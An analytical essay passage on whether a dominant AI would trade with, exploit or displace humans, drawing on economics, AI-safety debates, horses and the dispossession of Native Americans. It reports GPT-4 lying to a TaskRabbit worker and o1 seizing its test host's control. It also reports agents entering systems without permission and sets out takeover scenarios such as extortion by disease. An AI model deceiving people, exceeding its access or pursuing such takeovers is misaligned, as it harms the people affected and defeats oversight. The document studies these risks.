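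*Legibility* is how easily one party can learn what another wants, what it can do, and which agreements it will keep. Greater legibility lowers both the noticing cost, N, and the dealing cost, C, so more deals meet the engagement condition.

Legibility might help even people who no longer produce much. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, responds to the objection that AIs could treat humans as humans treat wild animals. People who clear a forest often let its animals die because protecting them is too much trouble. He argues that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, trade and make agreements. They would keep their language and their ability to plan and organise even if they added almost nothing to the economy, and this would make them easier to accommodate.

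To trade with people, an AI would have to do four things, some harder than others: understand what they want, tell them what to do, check that they have done it, and rely on their promises.

### Wants and instructions

Wants are probably the easiest thing about humans for an advanced AI to understand. People often write about what they like, what they will pay and what made them unhappy with past purchases. An AI can learn more from this about people in general than about any one person, but it can ask the person. A wrong first guess does little harm if the person can correct it.

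Grace suggests in passing that an AI could probably work out how to talk to ants too, and she wonders whether it would want to keep trading with them for longer than with people. The skill that makes humans easy to deal with could also let an AI trade with other suppliers, so it might not need a plumber if it could hire an ant colony to clean a pipe.

Instructions for ordinary work are nearly as easy to give. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, describes a hypothetical AI that cares only about discovering prime numbers. It hires people to maintain its servers because steering repair robots would use computing power it could put toward finding primes, and it pays them with something like a vaccine formula. A technician can follow "replace the failed drive in rack 12" without knowing any number theory. Salib and Goldstein also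 expect AIs to tell people which skills are worth learning, much as employers do now through job advertisements and wages.

Some work may be harder to divide. Conitzer's imaginary ants couldn't ask for an antifungal because they had no idea of one, and an AI might similarly want something that no human could picture. It could break the job into steps that each make sense to a human, but doing so adds to C. If a job has 50 steps and the AI spends $3 of computing on explaining each, it spends $150 before the work starts.

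### Agents that already do business

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Staff at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves when Claude asked them to.

Claude was good at finding out what people wanted and who sold it, but much worse at profiting from what it knew. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it soon found suppliers. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send money to an account it had made up. The business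 began with about $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800.

By December 2025, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the shop from losing money, but they still made odd mistakes. Claude was ready to fix a price in advance for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trade in onion futures since 1958. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

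Most of this trouble came from poor judgement rather than difficulty understanding the customers, and more capable models should have less trouble. But a month in one office is a small test, and the customers were mostly employees of the company that made the model, some of whom enjoyed trying to fool the model.

AI agents can also hire people for work in the physical world. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets them book people for errands such as collecting a parcel. Early press reports described many more people offering to work than jobs available. An agent that can easily find a worker through the website may still have no need for one.

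Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting across whole markets. They also expect it to become cheaper to find out what people prefer, confirm who they are and enforce contracts, which would make new kinds of market possible. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides for a workshop on the paper, explain that many transaction costs are labour costs, and advanced AI makes that labour cheaper. For example, an agent can read quotes and chase a supplier for less than a person can.

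Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion and of sellers making prices harder to compare, and they leave the net effect on people's welfare to be measured later. Congestion could partly undo the savings. Suppose an application takes $5 of a worker's time to write, and a job attracts 40 of them. If agents cut that cost to a cent, the job might attract 20,000. At ten cents to read each one, the employer would spend $2,000 on reading instead of $4. An AI employer could filter the applications, but the filter might screen out a good applicant.

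All of these agents act for people and under human law. Anthropic bore the shop's losses, and customers could complain to Anthropic's staff. So the evidence helps to estimate C, but it can't show how an AI would treat people if no court could reach it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents show that an agent able to ask for permission won't always do so, but they are weak evidence of how a dominant party would bargain.

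### Checking the work

An AI's speed helps less with checking, because someone or something has to go and look at the pipe. But the AI doesn't have to inspect every job. Suppose a technician can gain $50 by reporting a repair he never made, and an inspection costs the AI $20. If the AI inspects one job in ten, it spends an average of $2 a job, and a technician who would lose more than $500 when caught does better to make the repair.

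The $500 at stake could be a deposit or the value of future work from the same employer. People are far better partners than ants here because they have bank accounts, licences and reputations to lose. Spot checks work badly for faults that take years to appear, such as a weak weld, unless the welder or an insurer will still be around to pay.

The weaker party also has to check what it receives. The technicians who look after the prime-hunting AI's servers receive a vaccine formula as payment, and people would need trials to learn whether the vaccine works and what side effects it has. Paying the technicians in money would avoid the need for trials, as long as someone else will accept that money for goods.

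*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, suggests that two AIs that distrust each other might jointly build a third that represents them both. It argues that humans couldn't safely join such a deal because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Humans would face this problem even if they were perfectly legible to the AIs.

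Salib and Goldstein would narrow this gap by legally requiring AIs to disclose information to regulators, as public companies do, and perhaps also to record what they use computing power for and to hand over copies of their operating weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They oppose broad privacy rights for AIs because secrecy makes it harder for people to judge how powerful an AI has become, and two sides that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight. These conditions are sensible, but humans can impose them only if they are strong enough.

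### Who can promise for humanity

Promises are the hardest part because nobody can make one on humanity's behalf. A government could sign an agreement with an AI, but voters might replace that government, other countries might refuse to sign, and a few angry people could still cut a cable.

Suppose an AI makes an agreement with the 1,000 people near a power station, and the agreement is worthless unless all of them leave the station alone. If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that everyone keeps it is only about 37 per cent. If the AI instead makes 1,000 separate deals with the same people, it can expect 999 to hold.

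The large agreement need not be as bad as the figures suggest. Most agreements survive a few breaches, and governments spend a great deal to stop their own citizens from wrecking things. An AI could pay for guards, or make part of its payment depend on the cable staying intact, which would give neighbours a reason to watch each other. The commenter on Grace's essay who expected sabotage was also imagining people told to leave or die, and a decent offer would presumably make fewer enemies. But if even one person in a million still attempted sabotage, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and the damage each could do would depend on what they could reach.

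AIs would also have to believe what humans promise them. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could reassure AIs just by promising not to delete them. Such a promise benefits AIs and burdens humans, so AIs would expect humans to break it when the burden grew too great. A general peace treaty would be hard to enforce, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody would be left to bring it.

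### Many small deals

Their answer is to let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A person might give an AI some computing time in return for work on a vaccine, and make the same trade again the next week. Courts can enforce a contract of that size, and neither side loses much if the other breaks it.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* models the choice between attacking and keeping peace as a game with invented payoffs. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been.

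A single sale without enforcement has the same structure on a smaller scale. Each party gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if neither does. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. An enforceable contract cuts the payoff from cheating to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the agreement.

A successful attack earns 5,000, far more than any single sale, but it ends the game. A party that keeps trading instead can earn 5,001 from 1,667 sales at 3 each.

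That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would in general only increase the number of sales needed. But if each sale is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series of sales has a limited total. That total may be below 5,000, in which case no number of sales would be enough.

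| Fall in value from one sale to the next | Worth of an endless series | Sales needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.01 per cent | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.05 per cent | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.06 per cent | 5,000 | Never passes it |
| 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | Never passes it |

The fall needn't come from impatience. It could stand for the risk that trade will end before the next sale, because the other side attacks or has nothing left that anyone wants. With one sale a day, a fall of 0.06 per cent per sale comes to about a fifth per year. With a thousand sales a day, trade could win even if its value fell by more than 40 per cent every day. Legibility therefore supports Salib and Goldstein's argument in a way that is easy to miss, because cheap deals can be frequent deals. (This assumes that the thousandth sale of the day is worth as much as the first.)

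Trade can also fail when it is the better choice for both sides, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking than by being caught unprepared. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. If trade is worth 5,100, that threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

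*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is less optimistic about such trust. It uses a standard model from political science in which war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is normally a peaceful split that both prefer. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side thinks it has an even chance of winning. Each then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better with an even split. But if the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning while humans still think theirs is 50 per cent, the AI expects 64 per cent and the humans 40. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so no peaceful split can give both sides what they expect from war. The paper argues that such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war between humans and AIs would have no precedent.

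It also warns that fast-growing AI power makes promises unreliable, since both sides can foresee that next year's stronger AI will want new terms. Even limits on fighting would be hard to agree on. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI might have no cities for humans to spare in return.

Humans might have more trouble relying on an AI's promises than the other way round. Suppose people sell their labour today in return for a share of what the AI will own in 20 years. If the AI has become dominant by then, nobody can make it pay. It also needs human promises less and less, because it can punish people who break them.

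Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI powerful enough to attack with almost no risk or loss. They think it would have to be able to win before humans could destroy the chips and factories it wanted. Like Noah Smith, they think a more capable AI would have more reason to leave lesser jobs to humans, though the effort of dealing with people limits this. But in their game, humans are best protected while they can still fight back, which they couldn't do against a dominant AI.

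### Law among AIs

Barnett's argument relies less on human strength. He expects many AIs with different goals, which would all need rules for dealing with one another, and thinks humans could live under the same rules. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it has roughly human abilities and breaks the law, it risks prison or deactivation, which would stop it from making paperclips. If it can own property, it can buy wire and make them legally.

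An AI with far greater abilities would have less to fear from the police, so the example doesn't extend to a dominant party unless other AIs enforce the law. Barnett gives a reason they might enforce it on behalf of the weak. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Similarly, an AI that is powerful today may be weak compared with later models, so it could want a general rule against robbing less capable agents.

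*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* objects that the rule of law could cover AIs and leave humans out. An AI that took human property might not lose the trust of other AIs, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours. Unlike humans, AIs might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's minds. If so, they wouldn't need to prove their good character by respecting human property.

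The hen is a good counterexample to the claim that theft always damages the thief's reputation. It's a weaker answer to Barnett's point about getting old, because the farmer knows he will never become a hen, whereas an AI may well become one of the less capable agents. Much depends on whether AIs can inspect each other's minds. If they can't, "respect registered ownership" is a simple rule that every AI can monitor, and an exception for humans would make each AI wonder who will lose protection next. If they can, they could agree on the exception and verify that no AI intends to widen it.

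Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Barnett, doubts that the word "norm" helps at all. He thinks human norms hold because about 99 per cent of people strongly want the approval of those they respect and will go out of their way to shame the rest, and that rules among agents without that motive would need constant enforcement, including against the enforcers. Barnett thinks people mostly learned to respect property and contracts because doing so worked, and that rational AIs would learn the same. Even if he is right, such AIs would have a reason to stop respecting property whenever doing so no longer worked for them.

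### Easier to deal with, easier to exploit

Legibility lowers N and C but doesn't change G. Suppose a person's repair is worth $100 to an AI. If dealing with that person took $150 of effort, as it might with an unfamiliar species, the AI would lose $50 by hiring them. Because people are legible, it takes only $10, and the AI gains $90. Then repair robots improve until the AI can do the job itself for $8. The person's repair is now worth at most $8 to the AI, so hiring them would lose it at least $2 even if they worked for free and were as easy to deal with as before.

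Grace concedes most of this. She expects people will eventually be less useful to AI than ants would be to people if ants and people could talk to each other. But she sees no reason this must happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and she thinks humans may keep a range of niche uses for a while.

People could sell what they own instead of their labour. Salib and Goldstein note that such trade gives an AI a reason for peace only until the resources have been transferred. Renting out a resource could keep the trade going for longer, if the tenant keeps paying.

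Greater legibility can also increase trade while leaving the weaker side with none of the gain. Suppose five people can each do a job worth $110 to an AI, and the least they would accept is $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. If the AI has to offer everyone the same wage, it does best by offering $60, which three people accept. The AI gains $150 and the workers gain $60 between them. If it knows each person's minimum and can make separate offers, it hires all five at their minimums and gains $250, while the workers end up no better off than if they had refused.

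This needs a buyer with no serious competition. If several AIs wanted the same workers, they would bid the wages up.

The knowledge that helps an AI explain a job also helps it deceive the person doing the job. In a 2023 safety test described in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. The model produced an excuse that a person would believe, which nobody could do for an ant. It was far from acting independently, though, because human testers had set up the task and carried out the steps on the website.

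Threats also become easier to make. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational enemies can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. Byrnes replies that the bargain may be extortion. An AI could offer not to release a disease if people doubled its wealth, and people might sensibly accept. Five minutes later, the same AI or another could ask for more. As war came to harm the AIs less and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until the "deal" was a painless death in return for not resisting.

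Barnett accepts that some extortion could happen, but he expects AIs to create so much wealth that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. He thinks humans could realistically retire in comfort even if things go less than ideally. That depends on the extortioner leaving them enough to retire on, and Byrnes gives reasons to doubt it would.

Being a partner in a deal can put someone in danger. Byrnes imagines an AI that has a contract with people who manage their part of it badly. The AI expects to double its wealth if it releases a disease that kills them, and it has a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so a selfish AI that doesn't mind the risk would release the disease. Barnett answers that in the near future the survivors would retaliate, and that later, humans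 would matter too little to be worth attacking. The second part of his answer doesn't cover humans who still obstruct a contract.

Records that make people easy to trade with also make them easy to rob. Salib and Goldstein cite a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition to explain why a right to make contracts is of little use without protection from harm. The Inquisition concentrated on wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, whom it suspected of practising their old religion in secret. It made its victims surrender all their assets, which it then used to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

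## When the ground is worth more than the trade

An AI that finds people easy to deal with may still have a better use for the place where they live. The displacement value, D, is what it would gain by using their land, energy or matter itself, after the cost of clearing it. An AI that cares only about its own gain leaves people where they are only if

G − C > D

The noticing cost has dropped out, because the AI has already paid it.

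For the road builders, G − C is the $400 that the ants' work is worth after expenses, and D is what the builders save by not bending the road. (The earlier figure of $300 for G was after subtracting $200 for the bend.) The ants stay if a bend costs $200 and lose their home if it costs $1 million. Both sides of the condition must cover the same period, since a patient party may prefer a deal that pays a little every year to a single large gain.

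The builders can have both the $1 million site and the $400 deal if they can move the colony to a nearby field where the ants will work just as well. They will then move the ants instead of paving over them as long as the move costs less than $400. The value of the site doesn't affect that choice, because they get the site either way. A programmer could survive in the same way by working from another town, but a ferryman whose river is diverted into a pipe couldn't. Nobody could survive this way if the stronger party wanted all the ground.

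### Ten joules against ten thousand

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Armstrong compares what an AI gains by trading with a person to what it could make with the person's energy. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the AI spends 10 joules instead of 20 to get a video, so it saves 10 joules. With the 10,000 joules the person used to make that video, the AI could have made 500.

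The gap barely narrows if the AI bargains harder. The person would accept anything better than one hamburger per video, and at that rate the AI would save almost 15 joules. The energy would still be worth more than 660 times as much to the AI as the trade.

Armstrong then supposes that the person can make 100 videos a day and that the universe will last only that day. He claims that the AI would try to seize the energy even if its chance of success were only one in 50,000. The energy would make 50,000 videos, so the expected gain at those odds is one video. But if the attempt failed, the AI would presumably lose at least the day's trade, which saves it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than 50 in 50,000, or one in 1,000.

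His conclusion still holds after the correction, because one in a thousand is a very poor chance for anyone to act on. He is also right that a more efficient AI would accept worse odds. If it needed only a tenth as much energy for both goods, the day's trade would save it 100 joules, and it would attack at odds of one in ten thousand.

Armstrong allows that the AI would hold back if it expected to lose more than it gained by attacking. Suppose it has a million joules a day of its own, and people would switch it off if it attacked and failed. Without trade, it would attack if its chance of success was above 50 per cent, and trade would raise that threshold to 50.05 per cent. Nearly all of its restraint therefore comes from the risk of losing its own energy.

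Countries rarely face such a lopsided choice. Armstrong points out that hardly any nation is better than another at everything, let alone hundreds of times better. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would damage both, then have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. A government would also have to persuade its own elites and voters to fight. These are good reasons for a rich country not to invade Britain, but they would matter less to an invader that wanted only the sunlight that falls on Britain.

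### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues against people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that catches all its light. To leave Earth its sunlight, the builder would have to leave a hole. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

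The displacement condition depends on whether people could sell the superintelligence something worth more to it than $77, not on the size of the fortune. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault would have to want the cookie, get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, and be unable to buy one more cheaply from anyone else.

That last requirement is the hard one to meet. If Arnault can get a cookie elsewhere for 20 cents, this seller's cookie is worth at most 20 cents to him. Likewise, a person's repair is worth at most $8 to an AI that can do the job itself for $8. A superintelligence that could run its own factories on Earth's share of the sunlight would compare human products with what those factories could make. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use the same sunlight to produce more of what the superintelligence valued than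 it could produce itself, and he is surely right about anything it knows how to manufacture.

People could live on much less than Earth's full share of sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone going. Even if crops turned only 1 per cent of the light that fell on them into food, growing that much would take about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In Arnault's money, that is about 4 cents instead of $77. People who gave up most of the planet would have to pay much less for the rest, but they would need another way to keep warm. A hole in the shell wouldn't be enough to keep Earth at the right temperature either. One commenter pointed out that Earth would get its usual sunlight plus a similar amount of heat from the shell, so someone would have to shield it.

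Yudkowsky admits that his argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. As evidence that AI developers are moving toward building one, he describes a security test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. The testers had asked it to break into a program that wasn't running because of a fault in their set-up. The model searched the network, found that another mistake gave it control of the machine hosting the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. He argues that companies reward such persistence because a model that gives up easily is worth less to them.

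A commenter offered a counterexample, a program called HexHex that plays the board game Hex. Its developers rewarded it only for winning, and once it is sure to win, it takes longer than it needs to finish. When they penalised long games, the penalty either had no effect or made it play worse. So a system that persists at a task doesn't always seek more than the task requires. Yudkowsky's better point is that one exception would be enough. If eleven superintelligences stop at a few gigawatts, the twelfth can still build the shell.

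### What clearing people away would cost

In the discussion under the essay, Barnett objected that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that getting rid of people would be worth the trouble. He argued that people would fight if they learned that an AI meant to take them apart for their atoms, and that the AI would also have to overcome laws and institutions. Other AIs might see it as violent and untrustworthy. In return it would get raw materials that are plentiful elsewhere.

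Barnett argued that these costs can be small as long as they exceed the gain. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it doesn't, because an occupation would bring it less than it would cost.

Other commenters replied that a superintelligence might kill everyone with a disease or microscopic machines before anyone knew there was a fight, and so lose close to nothing itself. Barnett reasonably doubted that the loss would be literally zero, but a shell builder could accept a small one-time loss in exchange for sunlight that arrives every day. His point about plentiful raw materials is more convincing for the atoms in people's bodies, none of which are rare, than for the land and light that people use.

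If Barnett is right, people would be safe because they can resist, because institutions protect them, or because other AIs are watching. None of these depends on what people have to sell. A community that produced nothing would be just as difficult to remove if it resisted as strongly and had the same allies.

Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence might spare humanity to impress alien superintelligences it had yet to meet, since they would be wary of one that had killed its makers. Sparing people would show good faith and take few resources. Someone answered that to such minds humans might be like rocks, which nobody can betray because nobody makes agreements with them. Barnett's version of the argument is more plausible because it relies on AIs that already deal with one another.

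People could also build a rival superintelligence, and Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A participant in the discussion replied that assigning several AI guards to every person would take a trivial share of a superintelligence's resources. If so, the threat adds little to D, though a newly built AI that still lacked the resources for guards would be at greater risk.

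### A better partner from the same supplies

A stronger party could also use the resources that sustain its trading partner to support a more productive one. People discussing AI were making this point by 2010. It involves comparing the gains from trade with the gains from replacing the partner, which Ricardo had no reason to do. The Sylvanians spend 50 hours feeding themselves. Freedonia's own people, working the same 50 hours on Sylvania's land, would make the same meals in 26 hours and have 24 left over (assuming their speed comes from skill and not from Freedonia's ovens). Trading saves Freedonia at most 4 hours, so it would gain more by replacing the Sylvanians unless doing so took more than 20 hours for each exchange it gave up.

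Countries can't usually replace foreign trading partners with their own workers, because they can't turn a foreign baker into one of their own and new workers take about 20 years to raise. Soares expects an AI to get around this by rearranging a person's matter into something it would rather deal with, or into a machine it doesn't have to pay. He thinks people still keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn the same ingredients into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, he expects far fewer cows.

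These calculations all assume that the AI is indifferent to people. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that even slight care might be enough to save them, because sparing them would use so few of the AI's resources. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. An AI that valued human survival at even a billionth of its wealth might leave people alone even if it wanted nothing from them.

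Christiano didn't find this very comforting, because he thought a slight dislike of people would be just as decisive. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent. He was most worried that AIs fighting each other would seize land in a hurry, since a lead of a few days might decide the war. Soares answered that his essay concerned only an AI that didn't care about humans at all, and that one with some fondness for them might replace them with a version it liked better. Yudkowsky limits his claim in a similar way. He argues that people couldn't buy the sunlight and that the size of the solar system wouldn't make it free, but he doesn't claim that nobody would ever give it to them.

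### When the work no longer pays for the hay

A weaker party can also keep its place and its trading partner and still not earn enough to live on. Horses are the most familiar example. In the 1910s Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules. By 1960, after farmers and hauliers had switched to tractors and trucks, about 3 million remained. Since 1890 the number of horses has fallen by about 40 per cent worldwide and about 90 per cent in Europe.

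The horses could still pull as well as before. Suppose a day's ploughing was worth $1 and a horse's keep cost 60 cents. Once a tractor could plough the same field for 40 cents, using the horse instead lost the owner 20 cents a day. The horse must still have had a comparative advantage over the tractor at something, but that didn't pay for its hay. Feed for horses and mules had also taken up roughly a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could now use to feed people or raise animals for meat.

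More than 6 million horses live in the United States today, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. Soares says the horses that outlasted their economic use are around because some humans care about them.

The parallel between horses and people is imperfect. Owners decided how many foals to breed and which horses to slaughter, and horses had no savings or votes. A person whose pay falls below the cost of food may have family, property or a state pension to fall back on.

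Seb Krier's 2025 website on comparative advantage divides work among ten humans and ten AIs. Even when the AIs are far better at everything, total output is highest if the humans work too. In one arrangement, the humans make furniture and offer therapy while the AIs do research. Critics objected that an AI has no use for furniture or therapy. Krier's defenders replied that he was discussing AI at about human level, not superintelligence. Both sides could accept the narrower criticism that the website shows who should do each task but not what anyone will earn.

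In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) uses a standard economic model to work out what might happen to pay. (By AGI he means AI that can replace human workers in every task.) Total output, Y, depends on technology, A, and on the amounts of labour, L, capital, K, and land, W:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L. Likewise, an acre of land earns cY/W. AGIs count as labour, and they and their equipment can multiply, but the amount of land is fixed.

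The table shows what happens if AGIs make the workforce 1,000 times larger, with invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. Each figure is a multiple of its starting value.

| What grows | Output | Wage | Rent of an acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, 1,000 times | 63 | 0.06 | 63 |
| Labour and capital, 1,000 times | 501 | 0.5 | 501 |
| The same, with technology 10 times better | 5,012 | 5 | 5,012 |

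In the second row, the economy is 500 times richer and a worker earns half as much as before. In the third, better technology raises the wage fivefold, but rent has still gone up 1,000 times as much as pay. If renting the land that grew a worker's food used to take 1 per cent of the wage, it now takes ten times the wage. Even if crop yields rose tenfold, it would take the whole wage. These figures depend on a simple formula that keeps land's share of income constant, which a real economy might not do, but they show how people can lose the land they need for food without anyone seizing it, because the AGIs' owners outbid them.

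When all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence forever, because hunger would reduce the number of workers until pay rose again. Barnett argues that AGI would replace this floor with the cost of running an AGI. He expects new technology to hold wages up, perhaps for many years, but not forever, because productivity cannot keep growing at a steady rate. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

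Whether people go hungry then depends on what they own. In the table, the owner of an acre grows richer in every row, because a high displacement value lets the owner charge high rent. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to be much better off after full automation even if wages collapse, since they can also live on other income, such as investment returns. Noah Smith expects governments to stop the owners of AI from bidding energy out of ordinary people's reach. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this is now a political argument rather than an economic one. The reply is fair, and it also applies to investment income, because shares and title deeds support their holders only while stronger parties respect them.

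### From furs to farmland

Native Americans owned a continent, much of which became extremely valuable to others. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) describes nations with defined territories, large-scale farming and trade networks that crossed North America. The early United States recognised them as sovereign. If owning valuable land were enough to protect people, these nations should have done very well.

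Europeans wanted different things from that land. A fur trader needed Native people to stay on it, because they knew where the beavers were and did most of the work of trapping them and preparing the skins. A settler who wanted to plant corn had no reason to keep them there. Over time, the settlers' interests came to outweigh the traders'. Hunters had thinned out the beavers in many areas, and in the 1830s hatmakers turned from beaver felt to silk. Meanwhile, the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870.

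By 1790, according to Carlos and colleagues, federal officials had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The new government had little money and no standing army, and a bow was more accurate than a gun and quicker to reload. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war to please a few intruders would cost other Americans, in taxes, a thousand times what the settlements were worth. The United States was not yet a dominant party, so its restraint in those years is weak evidence of how a dominant party would behave.

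Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled the choice between fighting for land and negotiating for it. In their theory, as The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains it, anything that made fighting easier for one side, such as better weapons, made violence more likely. The record fits this fairly well. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?* reports frequent treaties and few battles until about 1830, then a shift towards war. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change a little later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next three decades.

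Reason attributes the change to the standing army that the government created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to negotiate. Afterwards, soldiers did the fighting and taxpayers paid for it. Settlers could therefore gain from a war that cost the country more than the land was worth, which is what Jefferson had complained about. The army's separate effect is hard to measure because the settler population was also growing quickly.

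Cheaper force also lowers the price of a peaceful sale. Suppose land is worth $10 million to settlers and conquering it would cost $6 million. A buyer with no scruples will pay up to $6 million for it. If the buyer is a government that already pays for an army, and a campaign would add only $1 million to its expenses, it will pay no more than $1 million. Wood (1992) tested this idea on American treaties in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

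Native nations couldn't look for a better offer for their land, because after 1763 the only lawful buyer was the British Crown, and later the federal government. Rising demand from settlers might have made the owners rich if several buyers had been bidding and the courts had upheld the owners' rights. Instead, Carlos and colleagues report that the wording of land agreements shifted over the century from friendship and peace towards surrender and reservations.

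A count of treaties therefore exaggerates how much of the early dealing was free exchange. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) stresses that relations were often coercive even when the two sides avoided war. Peaceful deals also transferred a lot of land. Carlos and colleagues examined 1,855 present-day counties where the first transfer of Native land took place between 1790 and 1871. Half of those first transfers had happened by the end of the 1820s, before war became the usual method. The government could make deals and still get the land, because land was what it was buying.

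If takings followed the value of land, the places settlers wanted more should have changed hands sooner. Carlos and colleagues tested this in the same counties by estimating the chance of a first transfer from the number of settlers nearby, allowing for the number already in the county. Even a thin settler population in a neighbouring county made a transfer more likely. Settlers may have gone where they expected land to become available, which would exaggerate the effect, but particular cases also suggest that takings followed value. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed treaties in which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and one of California's senators explained that some of the reserved land lay in one of the state's best mining counties. The nations lost the land without compensation.

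Nobody seems to have measured the value of continued trade with the people on the land, so the evidence can't show that officials weighed it against the value of the land. It does show that being productive wasn't enough to protect them. The Cherokee in Georgia were farmers who grew more than they needed. After gold was found on part of their territory, the federal government relied on an 1835 treaty that only a minority group had signed, and the army marched the nation west to what is now Oklahoma.

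In Michigan the land was poorer and the climate colder, and officials pushed Native communities less forcefully to move west. Most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public auction with government payments for land they had given up earlier.

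## Models of a dominant party that can trade, take or ignore

On the American frontier, the value of land, the number of settlers and the strength of the army all rose together, so it is hard to tell which of them ended the treaties. In a formal model, an economist can change one condition and hold the others fixed. Thompson (2026) did this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* for a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight, and concluded that it would usually stop short of taking everything. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI cares little about the future.

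His AI's goal is to make paperclips, so it needs zinc, which people own. He then works through four cases in which people have less and less protection.

### Punishment and escape

In the mildest case, a government can punish the AI. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to respond. The AI does best by stealing without being punished, next best by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished.

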